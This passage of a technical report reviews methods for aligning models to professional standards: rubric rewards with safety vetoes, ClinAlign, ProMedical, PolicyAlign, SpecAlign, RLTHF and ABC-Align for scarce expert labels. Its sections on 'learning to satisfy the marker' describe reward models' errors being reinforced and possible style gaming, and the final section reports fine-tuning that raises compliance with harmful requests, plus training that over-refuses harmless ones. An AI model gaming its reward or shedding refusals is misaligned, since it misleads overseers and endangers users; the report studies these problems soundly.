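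Clinicians tended to prefer longer answers. Elhassan and colleagues measured how well features of the answers predicted the clinicians' choices, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.55, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.59. They call the second group surface features, though completeness can affect safety. Longer answers also received failing harmlessness scores more often (49.7%, compared with 22.6% for shorter ones), though this may be because difficult cases need longer answers.

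Caution, meaning a refusal or a referral to urgent care, had almost no predictive value (0.0002). Models were rarely cautious, so the study provides little evidence about whether clinicians dislike caution. When the cases were longer, harmlessness failures rose from 22% to 37%, but refusals stayed below 2%.

Elhassan and colleagues propose reversing a preference when the clinician rated the chosen answer lower on harmlessness or accuracy. This changed their ranking of the models, but it affects only a few per cent of pairs and leaves ties unchanged. A written standard can give the model more information because it specifies what an answer must contain.

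### From criteria to a reward

As in the earlier warfarin example, an LLM judge checks each answer against weighted criteria, and the score becomes the answer's reward in GRPO. A model can write the criteria too. Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific request, using a reference answer as a guide, and label each criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score, instead of adding up the weights.

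When scores are added together, several small merits can outweigh a dangerous omission. Suppose the patient on warfarin writes, "I hit my head this morning and now I have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" A blow to the head can cause bleeding inside the skull, and warfarin makes this more likely, so the patient needs urgent assessment. Answer C explains painkillers thoroughly but ignores the injury. Answer D says little more than to avoid ibuprofen and go to hospital now. The weights are again invented.

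| Criterion | Weight | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | 5 | yes | yes |
| Explains the danger of taking it with warfarin | 3 | yes | no |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 2 | yes | no |
| Gives a safe dose | 2 | yes | no |
| Sends the patient for urgent assessment | 6 | no | yes |

Answer C earns 12 of 18 points, a score of 0.67, while D earns 11 and scores 0.61. GRPO would therefore reinforce C, which leaves a possible brain haemorrhage untreated. A veto prevents this by subtracting 1 from the score of any answer that fails to send the patient for assessment. This lowers C's score to −0.33, below D's 0.61.

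Raising the last weight from 6 to 8 would also put D ahead, by 13 points to 12. But one more minor criterion worth 2 points, such as a reminder to read the packet, would put C back in front. No number of minor criteria can overcome the veto, but a judge who applies it by mistake ruins a good answer's score.

### Physicians correct a model's drafts

In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), physicians corrected rubrics that a model had drafted. GPT-5.1 first identified 7,034 medical requests among 103,575 from public chatbot datasets, each with a pair of answers. Three physicians compared each pair and chose an answer by majority vote. GPT-5.1 then read the request, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician corrected the draft and a second checked the corrections, and they repeated this until they agreed. About three quarters of the rubrics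 needed one round, and none needed more than three.

The votes also show why ordinary users' preferences are a poor substitute for experts' preferences in medicine. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of pairs, so any two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average, but physicians matched the original users' choices only 60% to 64% of the time.

The work took 111 physicians a total of 632 hours and cost $15,173, or $24 an hour. At the $140 an hour used in the earlier budget, it would have cost about $88,500. They spent an average of less than five and a half minutes per example. If that covers all three votes and both reviews, each vote or review took about a minute, which isn't long to check as many as 20 criteria.

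To reuse this work, Lyu and colleagues grouped similar criteria and condensed them into 119 general principles, which physicians revised until they agreed. The principles are organised by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. Under one principle for uncertain cases, the model should state its limits, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a low-risk way to find out more.

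GPT-5.1 then classified 16,872 new medical questions, retrieved an average of about 23 principles for each, and turned those principles into a rubric. No physician had to label the new questions. Qwen3-32B marked the answers during training with GRPO.

The table shows results on HealthBench and on its hardest questions, known as HealthBench-Hard.

| Model and training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench |
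|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no rubric training | 5.2% | 40.6% |
| With GPT-5.1's unedited drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% |
| With the physicians' edited rubrics | 22.9% | 51.0% |
| With rubrics from the principles, same questions | 24.4% | 51.1% |
| With the 16,872 extra questions | 27.2% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, no rubric training | 15.0% | 46.8% |
| With the extra questions | 33.4% | 59.5% |

The 30-billion-parameter model scored 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, higher than OpenAI's o3 (31.6%) but slightly lower than Baichuan-M2 (34.7%), a medical model of similar size.

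Most of the gain on the hardest questions came from GPT-5.1's draft rubrics, which added 16 points to the smaller model's score. The physicians' edits added another 1.7. On a separate test of medical safety and ethics, the model scored 85.3 with the unedited drafts and 81.7 with the edited ones. Editing helped more on the whole of HealthBench, adding about 4 points, and on a medical reasoning test, adding about 7. The drafts also used expert labels indirectly, because GPT-5.1 was given the physicians' preferred answers. The results therefore don't show what a model could achieve by writing rubrics without physicians.

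Using rubrics as rewards may work better than training a model on a teacher's answers that satisfy them. In a preliminary test, Lyu and colleagues trained the smaller model by SFT on answers that GPT-5.1 wrote to meet HealthBench's criteria. The model's score on the 3,000 training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 other questions showed no lasting improvement.

### A score in three parts

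Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, put a veto into the reward itself. Each rubric has main criteria, bonus criteria for qualities such as empathy, and safety criteria. If P is the weighted share of the main criteria that an answer meets, E the number of bonus criteria it meets, and V the number of safety criteria it breaks, then

reward = min(P + αE, 1 + β) − λV

The small number α sets the value of a bonus, and β limits how far bonuses can lift an answer above a perfect main score of 1. The penalty λ is at least 1 + β, so breaking one safety criterion cancels the highest score an answer can earn. Preference pairs follow the same priorities. The answer with fewer safety violations wins, and if both have the same number, the main score decides, with bonuses breaking any remaining tie.

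The dataset has about 50,000 medical requests with answers from three models. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics in batches of 500. Physicians corrected each batch, and the corrected rubrics became examples for the next one. By the end, 96.4% of Gemini's rubrics passed the physicians' review. GPT-4.1 marked whether each answer met each criterion, and its marks matched the experts' 93.2% of the time.

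Geng and colleagues trained a reward model on these marks, giving it one criterion at a time so that it could learn safety separately from empathy. They then used it to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. They divided the work differently from ClinAlign at almost every stage.

| Task | Lyu and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer | three physicians per pair | a fixed rule applied to GPT-4.1's marks |
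| Writing the criteria | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Correcting the criteria | at least two physicians per rubric | physicians, in batches of 500 |
| Marking answers during training | Qwen3-32B | the new reward model |

Licensed physicians labelled the answers to 795 separate test requests. The reward model built from Qwen3-8B ranked answers correctly 86.6% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the original Qwen3-8B and 76.4% for GPT-5. The test rubrics came from the same process as the training rubrics, which probably gave the new reward model an advantage.

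The paper's abstract says that training the answering model improved its accuracy by 22.3% and its safety by 21.7%. These figures seem to describe the reward model's improvement as a judge, which was about 22 points on each measure. The safety result is based on only 230 pairs. However, the researchers report that the answering model beat models trained with other medical reward signals, both on HealthBench and on their own test.

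Both projects are medical, but *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) proposed the approach for a conference on AI in finance.

### Starting from the policy

*PolicyAlign* uses a professional code directly, without rubrics or labelled answers. It's a form of the on-policy distillation described earlier, with one model as both teacher and student. Only the teacher has the code in its prompt.

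For example, a financial adviser who owns part of a fund might ask for help writing a letter to clients about it that leaves out his stake. The student model may write the letter as asked. The teacher model has been given a standard that requires advisers to disclose conflicts of interest, so it is more likely to refuse or to offer a draft that mentions the stake.

1. A strong model reads the policy and writes requests that would tempt a model to break it.
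2. A filter keeps the requests on which the policy changes the model's answer most.
3. On-policy distillation trains the student on the requests that remain.

The researchers used the American Medical Association's ethical principles, the American Bar Association's rules for lawyers and the CFA Institute's code for investment professionals, lightly rewritten as instructions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately for each field. GPT-4o then scored the trained models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5.

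| Field and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, MedSafetyBench | 1.75 | 1.10 |
| Law, GUARDSET-X | 3.94 | 2.08 |
| Finance, GUARDSET-X | 4.29 | 2.21 |
| Finance, TRIDENT | 1.93 | 1.13 |

The model kept most of its professional knowledge. Its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3%, whereas SFT on model-written safe answers cut it to 46.0%. Its accuracy on financial questions stayed at 42.0%, while SFT lowered it to 35.3%. The model still answered 99.3% of harmless financial requests and 98.5% of harmless legal ones.

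These results mainly concern how a model handles harmful requests. They don't show that its ordinary legal or medical advice improved, which a pharmacist's comparison of answers A and B would measure. MedSafetyBench also defines safety by the AMA principles used in training, and a language model judged the responses. A hospital could reasonably use this method to teach a model when to refuse, but it would need something else to teach good prescribing.

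A developer could also leave the policy in the prompt and skip the training. In a test with a general safety policy, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against the same 7B model from 61.0% to 43.2%, while training reduced it to 15.4%. The training took about 10 GPU-hours. However, training also made the model refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and its rate of full compliance with them fell from 94.4% to 88.8%.

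*Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) converts written rules into preference pairs. It samples 8 to 13 rules at a time from OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. One model plans how to provoke a violation, a second writes the request, and a third tries to answer within the rules. If a judge finds a violation within five turns, the violating answer becomes the rejected one. The model being trained is then shown the rules and answers the same request, and its answer becomes the preferred one for DPO.

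A pair costs about four cents to make. Training on 277 to 720 pairs for each of ten sets of rules raised average compliance from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B, and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. The rejected answers closely resemble the preferred ones, which helps a model learn where a rule's boundary lies. But the rules are for a general assistant, and GPT-4o-mini was the main judge, so the results don't show that the method works for a professional code.

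### Answers that a program can check

Some professional work has an answer that a program can check. The reward can then be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no LLM judge. An expert may still have to supply the correct answer, but only once, and the model can attempt the question any number of times. However, a program can check only part of most professional tasks.

| Field | What a program can check | What still needs judgement |
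|---|---|---|
| Medicine | a dose calculated from the patient's weight | whether the drug suits the patient |
| Law | a filing deadline, or the wording of a quotation | whether to file the claim |
| Finance | a ratio calculated from a company's accounts | whether the accounts give a fair picture |
| Engineering | whether a beam can carry a given load | whether the engineer assumed the right load |

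A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. A model that guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time, and GRPO will reinforce whatever explanation came before the lucky guess. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in mathematical reasoning. It also cites a study in which combining automatic checks with rubrics worked better than either alone. For a dose calculation, a program could check the number while a rubric covered the units, the patient's kidney function and the warning signs.

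### Missing criteria

A rubric can only reward what its author thought to include. The warfarin rubric at the start of this report would give full marks to an answer that missed a head injury, because its author had no reason to expect one. In ClinAlign, about a quarter of the rubrics needed more than one round of correction. Rubrics built from the general principles did slightly better on HealthBench-Hard than those the physicians edited for each question. Lyu and colleagues think this is because the principles covered more aspects of a good answer, which suggests that a rubric for a single question can leave out things that physicians include elsewhere.

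General principles are a useful safeguard, but they can miss the same rare case every time. Professional codes have similar gaps, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that missing or inconsistent rules limit what a model can learn from their method.

### Learning to satisfy the marker

A model trained on rubric scores learns what the marker accepts, which may differ from what the criteria mean. Qwen3-32B, which marked answers for ClinAlign, agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.6% of 11,446 decisions, but the comparison didn't involve physicians.

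Training can reinforce a reward model's mistakes. The reward model in ProMedical detected 86.8% of safety violations, and GRPO used eight answers per request. If all eight contained a violation and the errors were independent, there is a 68% chance that the reward model would miss at least one. That answer would probably get the highest reward in its group, so training would make it more likely.

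ClinAlign's criteria are also all positive, so an answer can gain by covering more points but loses little by rambling. Lyu and colleagues credit the physicians' edits with reducing the exploitation of vague criteria, but their main results don't measure this separately. The 4B model's creative writing score rose from 13.2 to 61.3 after training only on medical questions. The researchers see this as a general improvement in following instructions, but the model may also have learned a style that language models tend to reward, since a language model judged the creative writing too. Physicians could help settle the question by comparing the model's answers from before and after training.

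### Who interprets the policy?

Written criteria don't remove disagreement, as HealthBench's physicians showed. Models also have trouble interpreting the criteria. Geng and colleagues traced about 23% of GPT-4.1's marking errors to overly permissive criteria on medical risks, 19% to unclear standards for an answer's opening sentence, and 17% to misunderstood medical definitions.

Professional codes are often broader than rubrics. The AMA principles call for competent and compassionate care, but they don't specify whether a model should mention paracetamol. In *PolicyAlign*, the teacher model has to interpret such principles, and the student learns that interpretation. *PolicyAlign* assumes that the policy is clear enough to use, and acknowledges that real policies may be long, ambiguous or overlapping. A model trained on an outdated policy would also learn the policy's errors, though repeating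 a short training run with a corrected policy is easier than collecting thousands of new labels.

SpecAlign resolves conflicts between rules with a fixed order. Rules about the assistant's basic purpose outrank rules about content, and within each stage prohibitions outrank encouragements. This could cause problems in law, where the American Bar Association's rules generally forbid lawyers from revealing a client's secrets but permit it when necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. If the prohibition and the permission became separate rules, the prohibition could always override the permission. A lawyer who reviewed the extracted rules could catch this before the model generated any training data.

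## How should a small set of expert labels be used?

Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of its pharmacists' time and 20,000 patient questions, each with two answers from its model. If one pharmacist reviews each pair of answers and takes six minutes, the pharmacists can compare 1,000 pairs in total. An LLM judge can label all 20,000, but it will make the kinds of mistakes described earlier. The hospital has to decide which pairs the pharmacists should review and how much to trust the judge's labels on the rest.

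### Pairs the model is unsure about

A random sample is the simplest choice, but many of its labels teach a model little. If a reward model already gives answer A a 95% chance of beating answer B, a pharmacist's vote for A hardly changes it. Active learning, an older branch of machine learning, picks the items on which the current model is least certain, asks people to label them, retrains the model and picks again. One measure of uncertainty is entropy. If p is the probability that A wins, then

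entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is 0.69 when p is 50% and 0.20 when p is 95%, so by this measure the uncertain pair is about three and a half times as informative. Szep and colleagues list active learning as a way to get the most from labelled data, though it requires repeated rounds of training and selection.

Having experts label only the cases the model is least sure about has two weaknesses for a hospital. The model may be unsure because the answers are equally good, and physicians disagree most about borderline cases, so the pharmacists could spend their hours on choices with no clear better answer. And if the model is confident but wrong, for example that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the method will never send them that question.

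### Pairs the judge probably got wrong

Xu and colleagues look instead for labels that don't fit with the judge's other labels. Their method, RLTHF, works in rounds.

1. An LLM judge labels every pair, using a description of the task, the user's principles and a few examples.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels.
3. For each pair, the developer takes the reward of the answer the judge chose, subtracts the reward of the other answer, and sorts the pairs by this gap.
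4. Pairs with large positive gaps keep the judge's label.
5. Pairs with large negative gaps have their labels reversed automatically. People start labelling at the edge of this group.
6. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy of the judge's labels, then repeats the process from step 3.

This works because a reward model learns patterns that hold across many labels. If the judge usually prefers answers that warn about bleeding but chose one without the warning for one patient, the reward model will probably still score the answer with the warning higher. The gap for that pair is then negative, which suggests the label is a mistake.

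The researchers tested RLTHF on conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4o's judgements matched the human preferences on 74.7% of the conversations and 78.8% of the summaries. After people had labelled 6% of the conversations and 7% of the summaries, the reward models' accuracy on separate test data was 89.6% and 88.0% respectively. The researchers then used the reward models to label the full datasets and trained language models on them with DPO. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare these models with one that had only had SFT.

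| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, conversations | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o's, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues think RLTHF outperformed training on fully human labels because it filtered out some of their noise. That is plausible, but the differences are only two or three points, and a language model judged the outputs.

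How the developer used the human labels mattered as much as which pairs people labelled, because a few hundred expert choices can easily be outweighed by thousands from a judge. In the full method, each human label counted four times and the reward model trained on fewer of the judge's doubtful labels. Over five rounds, this raised accuracy on conversations from 75.0% to 87.7%. Without these two steps, the human labels raised it only to 75.8%, almost the same as the 75.7% reached with no human labels.

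Labelling in several rounds was up to 4.2 points better than labelling everything at once. Very small batches had no clear benefit, so the researchers suggest about two rounds, which should suit pharmacists who can't be on call for many.

The human labels came from existing general datasets, and the small percentages can still mean many labels. Seven per cent of the 92,000 Reddit comparisons, for example, is about 6,400 labels. At the earlier rate, with two physicians spending six minutes each on every label, these would cost about $180,000, more than the whole budget for 5,000 pairs. A small dataset may also need a larger share of human labels, because the method was less accurate when the researchers ran it on only an eighth of their data.

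RLTHF also has trouble when the judge is consistently wrong about something, such as drug interactions. The reward model learns the same mistake, so the reward gaps are large and positive and the pairs keep their wrong labels. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from the confident end, but it is less than 0.1% of the data, which would be fewer than 20 of the hospital's pairs. If 2% of the pairs depend on a drug interaction, a sample of 20 has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of them. The hospital would be wise to reserve some of its pharmacists' time for pairs that look easy.

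### More answers from the same pairs

Once the experts have finished, a developer can try to learn more from each label. The method in *GEM* has the model write up to five more answers to each request, with its reasoning, and score them using its own probabilities:

score = λ × (average entropy at the most uncertain steps) − (entropy of the final answer)

λ sets the balance between the two parts. Good reasoning, on this view, considers alternatives along the way and ends in a firm conclusion. Training then compares each answer's score with the group's average, much as GRPO does.

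The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 3,000 medical pairs made from questions on iCliniq, an online medical service. On another 500 pairs, the model matched the medical preferences 78.2% of the time. SFT on the same data reached 65.3%, while DPO and training with a separate reward model each scored between 70% and 73%. Training on the extra answers with DPO gave 73.0%, so the group scoring seems to account for much of the gain.

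These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers used the same 500 pairs to decide how long to train, and the labels came from "experts or heuristic signals", so it is unclear how many a clinician supplied. The score also rewards confidence, which predicted correctness poorly in Yang and colleagues' mathematics tests. A model that considers paracetamol and then firmly recommends ibuprofen could score well.

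### New pairs without new text

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create extra training pairs without writing any new answers. They work with embeddings, the numerical representations that DIAL also used. A small network compresses each answer's embedding into as few as 16 numbers, and a second network turns those numbers back into an embedding. Adding a little random noise to the compressed numbers produces a new embedding close to the original. The new embeddings keep the labels of the originals, preferred or rejected, and a small reward model then trains on all of them.

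The tests started from 1,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each request, the new reward model picked one, and Skywork, an established reward model, scored the choice. On conversations, the average score rose from 1.43 with the original pairs to 2.20 with eight times as many. Having a language model write the extra answers and retraining the whole reward model on them gave 1.93, and generating the data that way took 3.6 hours instead of 0.2. The method helped even with 100 original pairs, where a fourfold expansion raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93.

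The compression seems essential, since adding noise directly to the embeddings barely helped. Tao and colleagues prove that a new pair keeps its order if the noise and the compression error are small compared with the original difference in reward. This guarantee is weakest for close pairs, where expert judgement matters most. In medicine, an answer that recommends ten times the right dose may have an embedding very similar to that of the correct answer, and noise could obscure the difference. The tests used general data and another model's scores, so they don't show whether this happens with medical data labelled by experts. The method also adds no medical knowledge, so if none of the original pairs mention warfarin, the reward model won't learn about it from thousands of noisy copies.

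### Weighting experts by reliability

Some labellers are more reliable than others. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each person's reliability during training, without a test set of correct answers. The method applies to questions with a fixed list of K possible labels. If β is a labeller's reliability, from 0 to 1, and P(y) is the probability that the model gives to label y, then

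probability that this person chooses y = β × P(y) + (1 − β) / K

The formula treats each label as a mixture of the model's answer and a random guess. Training adjusts the model and each labeller's β together to maximise the probability of the observed labels.

For example, suppose the model is 80% sure that an answer is unsafe, but a labeller marks it safe. With two possible labels and a β of 0.9, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.23, of which 0.18 comes from the model's part. The label therefore has 78% of its normal effect on the model (0.18/0.23). With a β of 0.1, it has only about 4%, because under the formula the label is almost certainly a guess.

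Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM with small Flan-T5 models on texts labelled by crowd workers. On three datasets with workers of very different quality, REALM did best in all 12 comparisons, beating the strongest alternative, such as a majority vote, by an average of 2.9 points. It also works when each item has only one label, so voting is impossible. With simulated labellers, it beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 settings, including some on biomedical questions.

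The gains may be smaller for professionals. The researchers deliberately chose the best and worst workers from each dataset, whereas HealthBench's physicians differed little in strictness. REALM also estimates reliability only from the pattern of labels, so if several general practitioners share a misconception about a rare drug, the one specialist who disagrees may look unreliable. The formula could apply to preference pairs, since each is a question with two possible labels, but the experiments covered only classification and multiple-choice questions.

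### Expert texts that already exist

A hospital may also have discharge advice, leaflets and replies to patients that its staff wrote for other reasons. It can have its model answer the same requests, then use each expert text as the preferred answer and the model's draft as the rejected one, so no expert has to compare answers. The rejected answers contain the model's habits and errors, which training can discourage. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) used a general version of this approach, repeating it with new drafts as the model improved.

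Frankel, Zhu and colleagues warn in *ABC-Align* (2026) that such methods can stop improving or get worse as a model's answers lose variety or exploit the reward. Always preferring the same source is also a problem, as seen earlier with medical images. If pharmacists write in clipped notes and the model writes in paragraphs, training may teach the model only to write notes.

Giving both answers the same format and a similar length would reduce this risk, as long as the rewriting doesn't change the medical content. The hospital should also drop pairs in which the draft is as good as the expert text. Finding these pairs requires a pharmacist or a judge, so the labels still take some work, but reading a sample takes much less than writing new answers.

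### Measuring the teacher's bias

Most of the hospital's 20,000 pairs will still have only a pseudo-label from the judge, which acts as the teacher. If these are pooled with 1,000 expert labels, the expert labels will make up about 5% of the data. If the judge favours long answers, the trained model will too, and adding more pseudo-labels won't correct that bias.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the expert labels to measure the judge's bias. Suppose the hospital wants to know how often pharmacists prefer the more cautious of two answers. The pharmacists compare 50 random pairs and choose the cautious answer in 38 (76%). The judge chooses it in 31 of the same 50 pairs (62%) and in 60% of 5,000 other pairs.

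1. The judge's average over the 5,000 pairs gives a starting estimate of 60%.
2. On the 50 pairs that have both labels, the judge's figure is 14 points too low.
3. Adding 14 points to the starting estimate gives 74%.

In symbols,

estimate = teacher's average on many + (experts' average on few − teacher's average on few)

If the 50 pairs are a random sample, the judge's bias on them will on average match its bias on the rest, so the correction removes the bias on average. But the correction is uncertain because it comes from only 50 pairs. Suppose the pharmacists and the judge differed on nine of them, with the pharmacists choosing the cautious answer in eight. The corrected estimate would then have a standard error (how far an estimate typically falls from the truth) of about 5.7 points. The pharmacists' 50 choices alone would give 6.0, so adding the judge's 5,000 labels barely reduces the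 error.

Trusting the judge in part works better. The same formula can be rearranged with a weight λ:

estimate = experts' average on few + λ × (teacher's average on many − teacher's average on few)

With λ at 1, this gives 74% again. With λ at about 0.55, the best value for these numbers, the estimate is 75% and the standard error falls to 4.7 points. This is about as good as having 80 pharmacist labels instead of 50. But Frankel and colleagues cite a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that unbiased corrections can't cut the number of true labels needed by more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging.

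The same idea works in training, with gradients in place of percentages. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how to change the model to reduce its loss. Let E be the average gradient from the expert labels, T the average from the teacher's labels on the same items, and M the average from the teacher's labels on many other items. The corrected gradient is

E + λ(M − T)

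M and T come from the same teacher and the same kind of request, so their difference averages zero. The model therefore moves, on average, in the direction the experts' labels indicate, whatever the value of λ. PP-SSL, a 2025 method, adjusts λ during training.

### Accepting a little bias

The corrected gradient always gives E its full weight, so it inherits the noise of a small expert sample. Frankel and colleagues argue that when the teacher is good, it is better to accept a little of its bias in return for less noise. Their method, ABC-Align, uses

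T + a(E − T) + b(M − T)

where a is the weight on the expert correction and b the weight on the teacher's additional labels. With a at 1, this is the previous formula. With a at 0 and b at 1, the experts have no influence at all.

The best value of a depends on three quantities.

- B is the teacher's bias, meaning the size of the difference between the average gradient from its labels and the average gradient from expert labels, over all requests.
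- n is the number of expert labels used in a training step.
- S is the part of the variation among the experts' gradients that the teacher's gradients on the same items can't predict.

If there are many pseudo-labels and b has its best value, the expected squared error of the gradient is

error = (1 − a)² × B² + a² × S/n

The part with B² is the bias left in, which shrinks as a rises. The part with S/n is the noise from having few expert labels, which grows as a rises. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best balance:

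a = B² / (B² + S/n), with error = a × S/n

An unbiased method must keep *a* at 1, so its error can't fall below *S*/*n* however many pseudo-labels it uses. In the table, *S* is 1.

| Teacher's squared bias, B² | Expert labels, n | Best a | Error with the best a | Best unbiased method | Teacher's labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.0067 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
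| 0.01 | 500 | 0.83 | 0.0017 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

With a good teacher and 50 expert labels, accepting some bias cuts the error to a third of the unbiased minimum. If the teacher is bad, the formula relies almost entirely on the expert labels and barely improves on that minimum. More expert labels also raise a, because they make the correction more reliable.

In practice nobody knows B or S. For reward models and DPO, ABC-Align adjusts a and b after each step to reduce an estimate of the error. For GRPO, it splits the expert-labelled requests into two halves and estimates the bias from how closely the halves agree about the teacher's mistakes. Both procedures depend on the expert labels they are meant to supplement, so their estimates will be noisy when labels are very scarce.

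### How well does it work?

Frankel and colleagues tested ABC-Align on general data, where the dataset's human preferences served as expert labels. They trained the scoring layer of a reward model built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 80,000 pairs. In the hardest setting, 1% of the pairs (nearly 800) kept their human labels. The rest had pseudo-labels, made by reversing the human choice at random 20% of the time. ABC-Align reached an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for PP-SSL, the next best method, and 0.64 for training on the human labels alone.

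A teacher that errs at random is the easy case, as the earlier comparison of two judges showed. By the formula given there, 77,000 labels with a 20% error rate are worth about 28,000 clean ones, so simple pooling should have done well. Surprisingly, it trailed ABC-Align by 3 to 7 points across the tests. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In a further experiment that should have been easier, with 5% human labels and only 10% of the pseudo-labels wrong, ABC-Align scored about 0.68 and the best version of PP-SSL about 0.67.

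Small reward models also served as teachers, with people labelling 5% of the pairs. These models' errors clustered around features such as length and formatting, which is closer to what a hospital would face with an LLM judge.

| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
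| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

ABC-Align did best in every row, and pooling clearly hurt performance when the teacher was poor. But the best teacher matched people's preferences 82% of the time, so a developer who had it could have used it as the reward model and outperformed every method in the top row. In the bottom row, ABC-Align still gained 5 points over the human labels alone, even though its teacher was a model with a random scoring layer and so contained no information about people's preferences. Some of the improvement may therefore come from steadier training rather than from information in the teacher.

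For DPO, the researchers trained all the parameters of Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, again reversing 10% of the labels at random to make pseudo-labels. With 5% of the original labels, ABC-Align picked the preferred answer with an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for PP-SSL, 0.67 for pooling and 0.64 for the original labels alone. Using 30% of the original labels without a teacher gave only 0.68. But GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's ratings, so the "human" labels in this test were a model's judgements.

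The GRPO test used school mathematics. A program checked the answers to 5% of the problems, and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. ABC-Align solved 72.1% of the test problems, and 75.2% when the program checked 30%. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind. None of the tests involved a professional field.

### Random samples and targeted ones

Prediction-powered methods rely on experts labelling a random sample of all the requests, so they conflict with the advice to send experts the pairs a judge probably got wrong. If the pharmacists see only the judge's likely mistakes, the judge will look much worse than it is, and the correction will be too large.

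A developer can resolve this by setting the probability that each pair is chosen and weighting its label by the inverse of that probability. Suppose 2,000 of the hospital's 20,000 pairs look doubtful. The pharmacists label 500 of these and 500 of the other 18,000, choosing at random within each group. Each label on a doubtful pair then stands for 4 pairs, and each of the others stands for 36. The weighted sample represents all 20,000 pairs, even though half of the labels are on the doubtful tenth. Frankel and colleagues cite several methods that combine prediction-powered inference with this kind of selection, but ABC-Align assumes a plain random sample.

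Weighting can also help with rare dangers. The bias B is an average over all requests, so a judge that is wrong only about drug interactions may have a small B, and ABC-Align would then give the pharmacists' correction little weight. A hospital that already knows warfarin is dangerous can put every pair that mentions it in the group its pharmacists are most likely to check, and measure the judge's bias on that group separately.

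## Does fine-tuning on specialised data weaken a model's safety training?

Training on the hospital's 20,000 questions can make a model more willing to help someone who wants to poison a relative, even though nearly all of the questions come from patients with an honest reason to ask and the right response is usually to help.

Part of the reason is that the SFT loss doesn't penalise a model for refusing less if no example answer contains a refusal. A model's first few words also usually determine whether it refuses or helps. Suppose a safety-trained model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time (log-odds of 4.6). If training on thousands of helpful examples lowers those log-odds by 5, the model opens with a refusal only 40% of the time. The same parameters also serve many purposes, so training that improves dosage advice can alter parameters that refusals depend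 on.

The finding that fine-tuning can weaken safety training goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies. A few deliberately harmful training examples removed most of the safety behaviour. Ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca, which Hitachi also used, weakened it too, though less. Screening for harmful text doesn't prevent the weakening from ordinary data, because harmless examples contain nothing for a toxicity filter to catch (*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, 2026).

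### How refusals fail

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harmless Alpaca examples. They compared training all the parameters with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small set of added parameters. The first three columns of figures show how often each model complied with harmful requests, according to an LLM judge. The last shows its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

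| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 | MMLU, before and after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all parameters | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% | 68.6% → 28.0% |
| Llama, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.6% → 65.3% |
| Qwen, all parameters | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% | 74.3% → 50.6% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.3% → 71.7% |

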